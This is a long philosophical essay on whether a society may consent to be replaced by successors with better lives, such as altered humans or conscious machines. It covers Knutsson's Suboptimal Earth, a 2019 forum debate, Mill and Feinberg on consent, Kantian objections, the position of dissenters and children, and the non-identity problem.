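# Whether It Is Acceptable for People to Agree to Be Replaced by Beings with Better Lives

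## The case of voluntary replacement and the two arguments about it

Voluntary replacement is a thought experiment in moral philosophy in which the people who now exist freely agree to be replaced by other beings, the successors, whose lives will go better than their own. The successors might be genetically altered humans, another biological species or conscious machines, and most of the arguments apply in the same way to all of these. People disagree about whether the agreement makes the replacement acceptable, and whether an outsider who still dislikes it is entitled to object.

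The case grew out of an objection to total utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative yields a greater sum of welfare. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one living it. The sum is everything good in all lives minus everything bad, regardless of whose lives they are. So if someone painlessly killed everybody and replaced them with an equal number of equally happy people, the total would stay the same, and a total utilitarian would have no grounds to object. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, discussed this as the Replacement Argument. In a passage that Knutsson (2019) quotes in *The world destruction argument*, Jamieson reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of this argument and the Repugnant Conclusion (the claim that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is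 better than a smaller one with excellent lives).

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, restated the argument as "Suboptimal Earth". In this scenario, someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with new sentient beings, such as modified organisms, brains in vats, or machines. The future sum of welfare would then be greater, possibly by very little. According to total utilitarianism, killing and replacing everyone would be right.

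Under the theory, that small increase changes the killing from permitted to required. Suppose the only options are to replace everyone or to leave them alone. In Jamieson's version, both options produce the same sum, so either is right. In Suboptimal Earth, replacement produces a larger sum, so leaving people alone is wrong, however small the difference.

The sum can also rise just because there are more beings. The National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011) gives an example about meat eating: if it is good to create happy life, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as it can, and almost all humans should make way for a much larger number of small happy animals. Voluntary replacement differs from this variant because the successors have better lives, whether or not there are more of them.

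### What Knutsson used the case for

Knutsson used Suboptimal Earth to defend negative utilitarianism, the theory that only minimizing the sum of suffering matters, not to refute utilitarianism. Critics have long objected that negative utilitarianism would make it right to kill everyone painlessly if someone could, since the dead do not suffer. Knutsson traces the objection to Ingemar Hedenius in 1955, who raised it against a related view of his own, and to R. N. Smart in 1958. The critics usually preferred total utilitarianism or something close to it. Knutsson replies that cases like Suboptimal Earth count against total utilitarianism at least as much as the old objection counts against negative utilitarianism, so the objection is no reason to abandon negative utilitarianism for total utilitarianism.

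He supports this partly by pointing out that total utilitarianism sometimes recommends killing everyone when negative utilitarianism does not. Suppose that humanity, if it continues, will have 100 units of good and 40 of suffering, a net sum of 60, while its successors would have 200 of good and 120 of suffering, a net sum of 80. A total utilitarian must replace humanity, but a negative utilitarian must not replace it with these successors, because suffering would triple.

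Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent something bad is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots a person who is about to kill. He thinks killing to create extra happiness has no such excuse. This argument is weaker than it looks, because in his examples the killing either relieves the one who dies or stops an attacker, whereas killing everyone to end suffering would also kill people who threaten nobody and want to go on living. He also denies that positive welfare exists at all, which most readers won't accept.

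Knutsson (2017, the date of the first online draft) considers two further defences of total and negative utilitarianism. One is that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best act in practice. The other is that a good utilitarian would cultivate a character that rules out such acts. He finds neither defence stronger for total utilitarianism than for negative utilitarianism. He adds that the appeal to character fails anyway, because the act could still be right under the theory even if no decent person would do it.

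Two of Knutsson's choices limit how far his paper applies to a society that agrees to its own replacement. First, he concentrates on a single agent who acts on everyone else, while such a society is a group. He remarks that the inquiry would look quite different for some group agents, such as a world government. Second, he treats violence as central, but a willing society may not need any. The objection he examines is about killing, and he distinguishes it from the complaint that a theory would have people peacefully give up too much.

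### The 2019 discussion

The case of the willing society entered the debate within days of the paper's publication. On 6 September 2019, Richard Ngo described Suboptimal Earth in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* (richard_ngo 2019), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. He asked whether self-described utilitarians "bite the bullet", meaning accept the implication, and how opinion is distributed among academic utilitarians.

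Nobody could answer the second question. Knutsson said he could not think of any traditional utilitarian who had discussed the argument. Another participant, Michael St Jules, cited a survey in which 23.6% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results, but he said he could only guess how many of them accept replacement. On the first question, some participants accepted the conclusion, including one who would rather reject the intuition than the framework.

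Carl Shulman gave the most influential reply, at least judging by how much of the discussion it set off. He began by saying that he does not identify as a utilitarian. His objection was contractarian. Contractarianism grounds moral rules in terms that people with different aims could all accept, each of them doing better under the rules than in a fight of all against all. Killing and replacing everyone plainly breaks any such terms. Shulman's comments in Ngo's thread contain two separate points that are easy to run together:

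- Even a convinced utilitarian has practical reason to commit in advance never to do this. People who fear such treatment will fight utilitarians, and people who don't fear it will trade with them, which yields far more.
- Apart from any such calculation, the contractarian objection greatly outweighs the utilitarian case. Shulman said that he would still reject replacement if the practical reasons vanished.

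Magnus Vinding noted in the same thread that the second point does not defend utilitarianism, and Shulman had not claimed that it did. Knutsson questioned the first point further. He imagined a leader so powerful that the wishes of those who disagree have no tactical importance, and asked whether killing and replacing them would then be best. Shulman thought that even this leader would have practical worries, for instance about what the choice indicates about how similar rulers elsewhere behave. But he accepted that if one stipulated these worries away, the leader would commit atrocities. He said this gives everyone else a reason to prevent such a person from gaining power.

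On 8 September Wei Dai proposed a variant in which almost all humans have adopted utilitarianism and have fully colonised the universe. Someone then invents a technology that can replace humans with beings of greater welfare. Dai first wrote that the utilitarians should all choose to die so that the new beings can exist. He later adopted Ngo's milder wording, that utilitarianism endorses humans "voluntarily replacing themselves".

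Dai explained a few days later that he wanted the variant to be a case to which concerns about contractarianism and moral uncertainty clearly do not apply. The details fit this aim, since nobody breaks the terms on which people live together if they all replace themselves willingly, and people who are all convinced of the same theory have no reason to hedge against others. A fully colonised universe also presumably has no empty region where the successors could live alongside everyone else, so people have to choose between the two populations.

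The variant does not quite do the job. Ngo said of his own rewording that it gets rid of "(most of)" the contractarianism, and the reservation is right, because Dai wrote "almost all humans". Anyone outside the majority has Shulman's objection intact, and a large majority of willing neighbours does nothing to weaken it. Only unanimity removes it. (Dai's post also led into a long exchange about whether a moral theory can apply only to the people who accept it, which is a separate matter.)

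St Jules replied to Dai with two arguments. Elsewhere in Ngo's thread, he describes utilitarianism and consequentialism as the views he has most sympathy for.

### The two arguments

About the people in Dai's variant, St Jules wrote that "that is their own belief", that "they aren't (necessarily) harming others", and that he therefore did not find the case nearly as repugnant. With the steps spelled out:

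1. The people who give way are acting on their own belief about what they should do.
2. They do not harm anyone else by giving way.
3. A replacement that people carry out from their own belief, without harming others, is much less repugnant than one that somebody forces on them.
4. So voluntary replacement is much less repugnant than forced replacement.

The argument concludes only that voluntary replacement is much less repugnant than killing everyone alive, and it could still be wrong. To show that it is acceptable, premise 3 would have to be replaced with the stronger premise that conduct is acceptable whenever it harms nobody who has not agreed to it, which St Jules doesn't assert. The word "necessarily" also qualifies his second premise, leaving open that some version of the case does harm others.

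The argument's premises also don't mention the successors' welfare, which only explains why the people agree. If the argument works, it works equally well for a society that agrees to die out and leave an empty planet. Someone who finds the empty planet much more troubling than one full of flourishing successors must have a further consideration in mind, probably about how good the two outcomes are.

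St Jules has since used the same pattern of reasoning in *Repugnance and replacement* (2024). In one case there, one million very happy people could become slightly happier by creating 99 million others with lives barely worth living. If the million decline, he writes, "it's no one else's business", because they hurt only themselves and the others will never exist to have a claim. The argument has more to explain in voluntary replacement, because people step aside for someone instead of declining to create anyone.

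His second argument is about the person who objects. If everyone in the hypothetical agrees on what to do and accepts the consequences, he wrote, then "disagreeing with the outcome seems worse to me than accepting it", because "you want your views to trump everyone else's". In premises:

1. Everyone in the society agrees on what they should do and accepts the consequences.
2. Anyone who still disagrees with the outcome wants his own view to override the views of all of them.
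3. Wanting that is worse than accepting the outcome.
4. So disagreeing with the outcome is worse than accepting it.

Here "almost all" has become "everyone", which closes the gap in Dai's variant. The objector therefore cannot be a member of the society, only an observer or a reader of the thought experiment. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which St Jules softens with the words "in effect". The premise is true of an observer who wants to stop the replacement, but much less obviously true of one who thinks it a terrible mistake and would still let the society go ahead.

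People often strengthen the second argument by saying that it is paternalistic to object to the choice of a fully informed and unanimous society. St Jules used neither "fully informed" nor "paternalistic", and both terms make his argument more precise. In a fully informed consensus, everyone concerned agrees and knows all the relevant facts, so critics cannot reply that people have misunderstood what they are agreeing to. Dai's variant does not require this. The humans in it share a moral theory, but they could still be wrong about the machines they have just built. On the standard account, paternalism is interfering with a person without their consent and for their own good. Accusing objectors of paternalism is therefore more specific than accusing them of wanting their views to prevail, since they might object for reasons other than the good of the people making the choice.

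Neither argument depends on total utilitarianism. On that theory, replacement is right if it increases total welfare, and a society that refused such a replacement would be acting wrongly. Agreement matters only insofar as it affects that total. Total utilitarians therefore don't need either argument, and both are meant for people who think consent makes a moral difference.

### Three questions and two routes

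Much of the disagreement about replacement comes from running three questions together.

1. Is the outcome worse? This asks for a comparison between the world with the successors and the world in which humans continue.
2. Is the act wrong? This asks whether the people who bring the replacement about do something they should not.
3. May anyone prevent it? This asks what others may do to stop them.

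In Ngo's thread, a commenter called Ramiro separated the first two, complaining that Suboptimal Earth conflates an evaluation with a decision. Shulman's remark that others have reason to stop the powerful leader answers the third.

In ordinary life, whether an act makes the world worse, whether it is wrong, and whether others may prevent it often have different answers. If a gifted painter gives up painting, the world may be worse for it, yet she has wronged nobody. If a man breaks a promise to have lunch with a friend, he has probably acted wrongly, but nobody may force him to go. Under total utilitarianism, comparing the total wellbeing in each outcome settles both whether an act is right and whether preventing it is right, while other theories allow the three answers to differ.

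St Jules's first argument is mainly about the second question. If something is less repugnant because it harms no others, the people who do it are less at fault, but the world they leave behind could still be worse. The second argument is harder to place, because "disagreeing with the outcome" sounds like an answer to the first question, while wanting one's views to "trump" other people's seems to be about the third. The argument is much more persuasive about the third question.

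There are also two ways a society could agree to be replaced. In replacement by childlessness, people live out their lives, have no children and leave the world to the successors. In replacement by consented death, they agree to die earlier than they otherwise would. Dai's first wording describes consented death, and the wording he took from Ngo covers both. The distinction predates their exchange. Knutsson notes that when David Heyd raised the annihilation of humanity as an objection to negative utilitarianism in 1992, he wrote only of collective voluntary death and of not having children, never of people killing others.

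Writers who welcome replacement tend to make it sound like the gentler option. In a 2016 newspaper article that Knutsson translates, the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö asks why people would not "step down" in favour of beings who are wiser, more peaceful and better at living. Knutsson suggests that Tännsjö may mean a peaceful and gradual change. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humans should engineer their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. Its main premise is that we have strong moral reason to provide a much better world for future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. That condition is far easier to meet if nobody has to die early.

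For a total utilitarian, the route matters only through its effect on total welfare. Early death takes years of welfare from the living, and it may also bring the successors' lives forward. The route matters much more for the two arguments about consent. Childlessness shortens nobody's life, so no one has to give up a claim against being killed, and most people already think that adults may decide not to have children. Consented death is much harder to justify by agreement, because the agreement must make it permissible to end a life that would have gone on well. On either route, the human generations that would otherwise have followed never come to exist, and nobody can ask them whether they agree.

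## The harm principle and what consent can and cannot waive

St Jules's first argument is close to one that liberals have used for more than 150 years. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. This is the harm principle, and Mill meant it to restrain public opinion as well as the law.

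Mill thought people should be free to act as they choose when their conduct affects only themselves, or when it affects others "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". The second case matters here because replacing a society affects everybody in it. When people die early or have no children, others lose friends, doctors and a future workforce. On Mill's view, these losses don't justify interference if the people who bear them have agreed to them. He also thought that adults may join together for any purpose that doesn't harm others, provided nobody forces or deceives them.

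In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg explains why consent should have this effect. "Harm" can mean a setback to someone's interests, or it can mean a wrong, which violates someone's rights. His earlier volume, *Harm to Others*, argues that the harm principle concerns only setbacks that are also wrongs. A boxer who loses two teeth in a fair fight has suffered a setback, but his opponent has not wronged him, because he agreed to the fight. Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, nobody wrongs a person by doing what that person has consented to. Gerald Dworkin's *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) restates the maxim with the condition that the person has "fully consented", and much of the difficulty with replacement comes from that condition.

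Feinberg also thinks that death can harm the person who dies, because it defeats interests he had while alive. So a society that agrees to die early suffers an enormous harm, in the sense of a setback to its members' interests. If St Jules is right that its members harm nobody else, that is only because none of them wrongs another. For Feinberg, the maxim applies whether people end their own lives or somebody else does it at their request.

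The case against preventing voluntary replacement then goes as follows:

1. People may use force against adults only to prevent harm to others, meaning setbacks that are also wrongs.
2. Everyone whose interests the replacement sets back has validly consented to it.
3. Nobody wrongs a person by doing what that person has validly consented to.
4. So nobody may use force to prevent the replacement.

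An outsider's horror at the plan does not count against premise 2. Mill said people should be free to act even if others think their conduct "foolish, perverse, or wrong", and The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* draws the natural conclusion that conduct doesn't harm people just because they disapprove of it.

In the same phrase, Mill protects conduct that may really be wrong. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* he discusses conduct that people suppose to be blameworthy but society may not punish, because the bad effects fall on the agent. So the argument establishes whether anyone may prevent the replacement, but not whether the people who carry it out act rightly or whether the outcome is good. To conclude that the act is right, one would have to add that an act can be wrong only by wronging someone. Mill and Feinberg don't need that premise, since they are asking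 when people may use force.

### Mill's slavery contract

Mill himself thought that society should not uphold a contract in which a person sells himself as a slave, and most countries treat such a contract as void. He gave two reasons. First, society lets people choose out of regard for their liberty, and a person who sells himself defeats that purpose by giving up all his future liberty in a single act. Second, when someone stays in a position he could leave, his staying is some evidence that it suits him. A slave cannot leave, so his staying provides no such evidence.

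Someone who agrees to die also uses his liberty once to give up the rest of it. If Mill's first reason is good, it applies to agreeing to die at least as well as to slavery. The second reason applies much less well. Much of what is terrible about the slavery contract is that the slave may change his mind and his owner will not let him go. Death may be a greater loss, but it leaves nobody trapped in an agreement he has come to regret.

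Feinberg thinks Mill should have dropped the first reason. If the state may overrule people to preserve their future freedom, it must ban all suicide and euthanasia, since death ends freedom. It might also have to ban cigarettes and fried food, since they shorten lives (Feinberg takes these examples from the philosopher Richard Arneson). Someone could answer that losing all one's freedom is different from losing a few years of it, but that would only justify allowing fried food, not euthanasia. So anyone who accepts voluntary euthanasia cannot object to a death the person consents to just because it ends their agency. They can still point out that euthanasia usually ends a life that has become very bad, while the people in a voluntary replacement have lives that go well.

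The slavery example that Feinberg finds most persuasive is also the closest to voluntary replacement. He imagines a benevolent person who does not want to be a slave but sells himself for ten million dollars, paid in advance to a sick widow's children or to medical research. Feinberg asks whether this is any stranger than risking one's life to climb mountains. Like this man, the convinced utilitarians in Dai's variant give themselves up for what they take to be a greater good.

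Mill's argument for respecting voluntary choices is hard to apply to people who sacrifice themselves for others. He says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, *to him*. But someone who sacrifices himself may expect to lose a great deal and think it worth it for others, so his choice is not good evidence of that. Mill also rests liberty on utility, in the sense of "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", and it is hard to see how those interests could support a choice to end mankind. Feinberg's view suits the case better, because he holds that a person has a right to dispose of his own lot in life whatever the effect on his own good.

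Mill and Feinberg nevertheless agree that the law should refuse to enforce slavery contracts. Refusing to enforce an agreement does not forbid people to act on it. A willing slave may go on obeying his master for as long as he likes, but the law will not force him to return if he leaves. Feinberg points out that enforcement would mean manhunts, captives returned in irons, and prosecutions of anyone who helped them escape.

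Enforcing an agreement to die would be worse, because someone would have to find and kill the people who changed their minds. Even readers who share Feinberg's generous view of consent have good reason to want this agreement to be unenforceable, so that anyone can withdraw at any time.

The comparison with slavery hardly applies to replacement through childlessness. People who remain childless continue to make their own choices until they die naturally, and for many years they can still decide to have a child.

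### Whether people can trade themselves away

Feinberg reads the maxim about consent as containing a conditional: if a person doesn't wrong himself by ending his life, then another person who ends it at his request doesn't wrong him either. Immanuel Kant thought that suicide does violate a duty to oneself. J. David Velleman, in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), defends a secular version of Kant's objection, aimed at people who claim a right to die whenever they judge that life is no longer worth living. His argument has five steps:

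1. What is good for a person is what it would be rational to want for his sake, out of concern for him. (Velleman takes this from Stephen Darwall.)
2. So a person's good matters only because the person matters.
3. The person must therefore have a value that does not consist in being good for anyone, including himself. Kant called this value dignity.
4. A person's good depends on his dignity roughly as the value of a means depends on the value of its end, so it makes no sense to weigh one against the other.
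5. Someone who ends his life because he isn't getting enough out of it does weigh them, and so treats himself as a thing with a price.

If this is right, consent doesn't help. Velleman accepts that others should usually defer to a person about what is good for him, but he sees no reason to defer about whether the person has dignity, because the person has no special authority on that question. He similarly holds that people have no right to sell themselves into slavery, because they would violate their own personhood whether or not the sale would harm them.

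Velleman writes about people who die for their own advantage, whereas people who agree to replacement die for the welfare of others, so step 4 does not automatically apply to them. The value of the successors' welfare depends on the value of the successors, not on the dignity of the people who make way. The argument about means and ends therefore doesn't rule out weighing that welfare against that dignity. A Kantian needs the further claim that a person may not be exchanged for anything, including other people's good.

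Velleman says that dignity requires people to respect the persons who exist but gives them no duty to create more. So the dignity that successors would have is no reason to create them, and the main reason to create them is their welfare. Someone who regards himself as a container of welfare, to be swapped for a fuller one, seems to have the attitude to himself that Velleman objects to.

But people generally admire a person who dies to save others, and do not think he has put a price on himself. Feinberg describes a dying patient who agrees, with some reluctance, to an operation that will shorten his life by a few days so that his organs can save several children. If a Kantian allows this, he has to explain why dying for the successors is different. He could say that the children already exist and will otherwise die, but then his objection depends on what people owe to beings who do not yet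 exist.

Velleman quotes a reply from the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that the right to life gives a person a protected option to live or die. On her view, a person who decides to die waives the right and releases others from their duty not to kill him. She adds that very bad conditions, such as pain that takes over a whole life, can overshadow even the great value of being a person. Velleman answers that dignity is not an honour that someone can decline. He thinks that unbearable pain can justify death only because it is already destroying the person as a rational agent. Their disagreement about pain has little bearing on replacement, where nobody is in agony and the people who die merely have lives less good than their successors', so defenders of consented death need Kamm's claim that a person can waive the right to life.

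Feinberg goes further and rejects the Kantian idea of respect, complaining that Kant respects an abstract "humanity" inside each person, over which the person has no control, instead of the person himself. For Feinberg, respecting someone means respecting his voluntary choices about his own life. Velleman would answer that nobody has reason to protect a person's options unless the person already matters. Feinberg could accept this and still say that a person who matters should decide what his own life is for. They disagree about whether a person's value limits what he may choose for himself or is a reason to let him choose, and neither refutes the other.

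Velleman's position also has an internal difficulty. He allows that death can be justified when someone can no longer live with dignity, and compares this to librarians destroying tattered books out of respect for them. He objects only to dying for certain kinds of reason. A member of the replaced society might say that he is dying for a moral conviction, and that sacrificing his life for it is how he lives up to his value as a person. Velleman could reply that the conviction is mistaken about what persons are worth, but he would then be disputing the theory that led the man to agree, rather than the man's willingness to die for it.

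Even if the Kantian objection shows that the act is wrong, it doesn't license others to prevent it. Velleman says he isn't sure that he would forcibly stop a suicide solely because it was immoral. But he holds that it is wrong to help with wrongful conduct, so his view implies that doctors and engineers who organised a mass death would be acting wrongly. The objection doesn't apply to childlessness, because childlessness ends nobody's life.

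### When agreement is valid

Feinberg thinks a choice can be less than voluntary because the chooser is incompetent, coerced, subtly manipulated, ignorant or mistaken, or in a temporary state such as exhaustion or rage. Hardly any real choice is free of all these defects, so he requires a choice to be more voluntary when more is at stake. He wants a higher standard for slavery contracts than for any other agreement, "except perhaps suicide pacts and voluntary euthanasia requests". An agreement by a whole society of ten billion people to die early would be a suicide pact, so it might have to meet a standard at least as high as the one for slavery contracts.

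**Competence.** Small error rates matter at that scale. If ten billion people ask to die and the screening wrongly approves one in every 10,000 of them, a million people die without valid consent. Feinberg suggests, as an illustration, that it is better to wrongly refuse a hundred would-be slaves than to wrongly accept one. Applied mechanically, that ratio would favour banning consented death only if more than about one agreement in a hundred were invalid, so the plan would pass. But the maxim about consent does not excuse the million deaths, even though they are a small fraction of the total. In replacement by childlessness, anyone wrongly approved is still alive when someone notices the mistake.

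**Information.** People would need to know a great deal about the successors, including whether they are conscious and whether their lives really go better. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), raises a problem that more facts of this kind don't solve. Some experiences, such as having a first child, change what a person cares about, and nobody can know what they are like without having them. A person facing such an experience can't choose rationally by imagining how each outcome would be for her and picking the one she prefers.

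Paul's problem seems more serious for childlessness than for death. Nobody has ever lived as a member of the last generation, and a person who has never had a child doesn't know, in Paul's sense, what she is giving up. But someone who agrees to die early gives up more of a life he already knows well, and being dead is presumably not an experience he could misjudge. He may still be wrong about the years he will miss.

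People can consent to things they have never experienced. Patients agree to operations they have never had, and couples agree to have a first child. But they can ask others who have been through it, while the last generation would have nobody to ask. It seems that their consent could be valid but would be less well informed than it sounds, which makes it more important that they can change their minds.

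**Freedom from pressure.** Each person's reasons for agreeing depend on what everyone else does. Suppose each of ten billion people would like to live on if at least half of the others did, but would rather die than live in a nearly empty world. If each expects the others to agree to be replaced, each will agree too. Everyone then agrees, even though they would all have preferred that everyone live on.

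Feinberg distinguishes agreements made *in* unequal circumstances from agreements made *because of* them. We can apply this distinction here by asking whether each person would still agree to be replaced if enough others were staying to keep a society going. In the example nobody would, so their unanimous agreement is worth very little.

One remedy is a rule that the replacement happens only if everyone agrees, so that no one who refuses is left in an empty world. But a single person could then block what everyone else wants, and if the vote is public, the others will know who did. Mill thought the pressure of prevailing opinion could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape". A secret ballot would help, although it wouldn't protect people from being told all their lives that they ought to agree.

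Merely having the option can create pressure too. Velleman argues in *Against the Right to Die* that recognizing some rights may harm many people. Someone who cannot choose to die needs no reason for being alive, but once he has that choice, others may expect him to justify staying. In a society that believes in replacement, everyone who lives on takes up room that a happier being could have, so people would face this expectation constantly.

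With childlessness, the pressure is weaker and builds more slowly. People can decline to have children without caring much whether their neighbours do the same. But as more people decline, schools close and the population ages, which makes having children less attractive to the undecided. No single couple has a noticeable effect. Feinberg counts such accumulative harms among the cases where the harm principle needs extra rules before anyone can apply it.

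**The chance to withdraw.** Mill held that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from every contract except those about money. Feinberg disagrees in principle. In an example he takes from Derek Parfit, a young Russian socialist signs away the estates he will inherit. He allows only his wife to consent to undoing this, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later he asks. Feinberg thinks the promise still binds her, because the young man foresaw this change of mind and gave up his right to release her. Feinberg admits that she might still be right to break the promise out of pity.

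By the same reasoning, someone who vowed at thirty to die at sixty, and who told others to ignore any later objection, would have no claim to be released from the vow if he objected at sixty. It is hard to believe that anyone should enforce such a vow, since that would mean killing a man who is pleading for his life, whereas the socialist's wife withholds an estate. Mill's view is more plausible here, and it requires that people who agree to be replaced be free to change their minds until the moment of death.

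If people are to be replaced by no longer having children, they have decades to withdraw their consent, until the youngest of them are too old to have children. But they can only withdraw in practice if they haven't already handed over everything a human society would need.

### The people who refuse

Dai's phrase "almost all humans" could leave out millions of people. If 99.9% of ten billion people agree to replacement, ten million do not.

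The others' consent does not waive the claims of these ten million. Feinberg illustrates this with a voluntary slave whose master orders him to commit murder. The slave can give up his own rights but not his duty to the victim, because that would give away the victim's right. The majority also cannot claim to speak for society as a whole. Mill warned that what people call self-government is the government "of each by all the rest".

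The same reasoning limits what the dissenters may demand. They can refuse to give way themselves, but they can't require 9.99 billion other people to have children or stay alive to keep them company. Mill accepts that people who pursue legitimate aims often disappoint others, as when the winners of a competitive examination disappoint the losers. But he also says that a person who has encouraged others to rely on him, and to stake their plans on it, acquires obligations to them. Nearly everyone in a modern society has done this. So the majority owe the dissenters something, even if not their continued presence, and there are three things they might do.

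- **Leave them a viable society.** Ten million people in one place could run hospitals and universities and have descendants. Spread evenly, they would number 100 in a city of 100,000, so most would have to move. They would also need land, working infrastructure and protection from successors who may be far more capable than they are.
- **Compensate them.** Money or goods might make up for having to move, or for lost trade. A dissenter who freely accepts an offer to give way has become a consenting party. If he turns it down and the majority go ahead anyway, they have forced a sale on him. And they cannot compensate someone for his own death.
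- **Override them.** Under the harm principle, the majority would have to show that the dissenters harm others by living on or having children. The only others who stand to gain from their absence are the successors, who do not yet exist.

Leaving the dissenters a viable society is by far the best of these options, and it would take little from the successors. An equal share per head would be 0.1% of the society's resources, and even ten times that would leave the successors 99%. Anyone who thinks consent matters in itself should accept that loss. A total utilitarian would not, if the successors could produce more welfare with the remaining 1% than the dissenters would. Leaving the dissenters a society makes the replacement partial, so it doesn't need unanimity, because each person decides only for himself.

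In replacement by consented death, overriding the minority means killing ten million people who want to live, and Shulman's contractarian objection applies in full. In replacement by childlessness, it means preventing them from having children, perhaps by sterilising them. They keep their lives, but the majority still uses force to control one of the most personal decisions anyone makes.

The majority could also override the dissenters without touching them. If 9.99 billion people died in the same month, power stations and hospitals would stop working, and many of the ten million dissenters would soon die too. If the majority instead stopped having children, the dissenters would have most of a century to gather in one place and learn the jobs that others were leaving.

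### Young children

Mill says that his principle applies only to adults, and that children need protection "against their own actions as well as against external injury". In a society with young children, "everyone agrees" can only mean that every adult agrees. If a fifth of the ten billion people are too young to consent, that is two billion children, 200 times the number of people who refuse.

Parents can't give this consent for their children. Mill complained that people treat a man's children as literally a part of himself, and he insisted that nobody should be free to do as he likes when acting for another. A parent may consent to a child's surgery because it is good for the child, but that reason doesn't authorize a parent to agree to the death of a healthy child with a good life ahead of her. Killing her would still override her, and she could not be compensated.

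Replacement by consented death would therefore have to begin with a long period without births, perhaps eighteen years, during which enough adults stayed alive to keep a society going and raise the youngest children. Those children could then decide for themselves. But they would have grown up among people who had nearly all decided to die and believed it was right, so their agreement would need more scrutiny than anyone else's. Those who refused would have the same claim to a viable society as other dissenters, but fewer people would be left to help them build it.

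In replacement by childlessness, the children live full lives, but they become the last generation. They grow old with nobody younger to look after them, unless the successors do. Compensation is a more serious option here, because the successors might give them a better old age than most people have now. But it would not replace the chance to have children, which some of them will want.

Adults who stop having children don't take away the existing children's chance to continue humanity, since those children can later have families with one another. But adults would take it away if they sterilised the young, or gave all the land to the successors while the youngest were still at school. Mill held that people who bring others into existence acquire obligations to them. Presumably one of these is to keep a human future possible until the youngest child is old enough to decide whether she wants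 it.

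## The successors and the humans who would never be born

St Jules's first argument depends on the premise that the people who agree to be replaced harm nobody else. The people who could be harmed include existing children and dissenters, but also the successors and the humans who would have been born if humanity had continued. The last two groups cannot consent, because they do not exist when the society decides. If replacement harms either of them, the society's agreement does not excuse the harm, just as the willing majority cannot waive the claims of the people who refuse.

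### Whether creating the successors harms them

The usual reason for thinking it doesn't comes from *The Non-Identity Problem*, in chapter 16 of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if a couple had conceived a month later than they did, they would have had a different child, and their actual child would never have existed.

Parfit's main example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start, which affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Her decision was not worse for the boy, as people might naturally tell her it would be, because his only alternative was never to exist. Parfit still thinks it would have been better if she had waited, and the non-identity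 problem is to explain why.

The successors are in the boy's position, except that their lives go very well:

1. Each successor has a life worth living.
2. No successor would have existed without the replacement.
3. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. Having a life worth living is not worse than never existing.
5. So the replacement does not harm any successor.

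Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, defends premise 4 against several objections, and most people who write about replacement accept it.

Premise 2 is true of the replacement as a whole but not of everything people do in carrying it out. Parfit describes someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. This harms the child, who would have existed anyway and walked through the wood unhurt. Departing humans who leave a reactor to leak may harm successors in the same way.

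Among humans, few large choices leave the same people to be born either way, since any large policy changes who has children with whom, and when. Parfit thinks that after a century or two, everyone alive would owe their existence to the policy their ancestors chose. But he also says that this non-identity problem arises from superficial facts about human reproduction, which need not be true of the successors. If they are machines, their builders could perhaps switch on the same individual this year or next. If a year's delay would let the builders repair a painful defect, going ahead now would be worse for that individual, and the builders could not use the non-identity problem as an excuse. Whether it would be the same individual depends on what makes a machine the individual it is, which is an open question.

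Parfit thinks an act can be open to moral criticism even if it is worse for nobody. He imagines a community that depletes its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under a more careful policy. The later people would not have existed under that policy, so depletion is worse for nobody. Parfit thinks there is still a moral objection to depletion, and that it is just as strong as if the same people would have existed either way. To explain the objection, he proposes the principle that if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people have a lower quality of life is worse.

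This principle does give grounds to criticise a society that rushes. If people create good successors now when they could have created the same number of better ones in twenty years, they are open to the same objection as the girl. But the principle also counts against keeping humanity going. If it covers beings who are not human (Parfit states it only for people), and there would be as many successors as humans, then it is worse if the humans live instead of the successors.

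### Creation without consent

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin rejects premise 3. She thinks someone can suffer a harm, such as pain or injury, even if the act that caused it left them better off overall. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot ask them first. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each, taking care not to hit anybody, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man admits he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint.

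Shiffrin explains the complaint by arguing that people may harm someone without his consent to prevent a greater harm, but not to provide what she calls a pure benefit. For example, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse, but not just to give him a superb memory. Creating someone never saves him from harm, because he didn't exist beforehand, but it does expose him to pain, hard choices and death. People who create the successors therefore impose burdens on them, without consent, for the sake of pure benefits.

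Häyry (2024) explains in *The Unthinkable Conclusion* that Shiffrin mainly wanted to show that people should be able to win lawsuits over their own creation even if their lives are worth living. Shiffrin did not conclude that having children is wrong.

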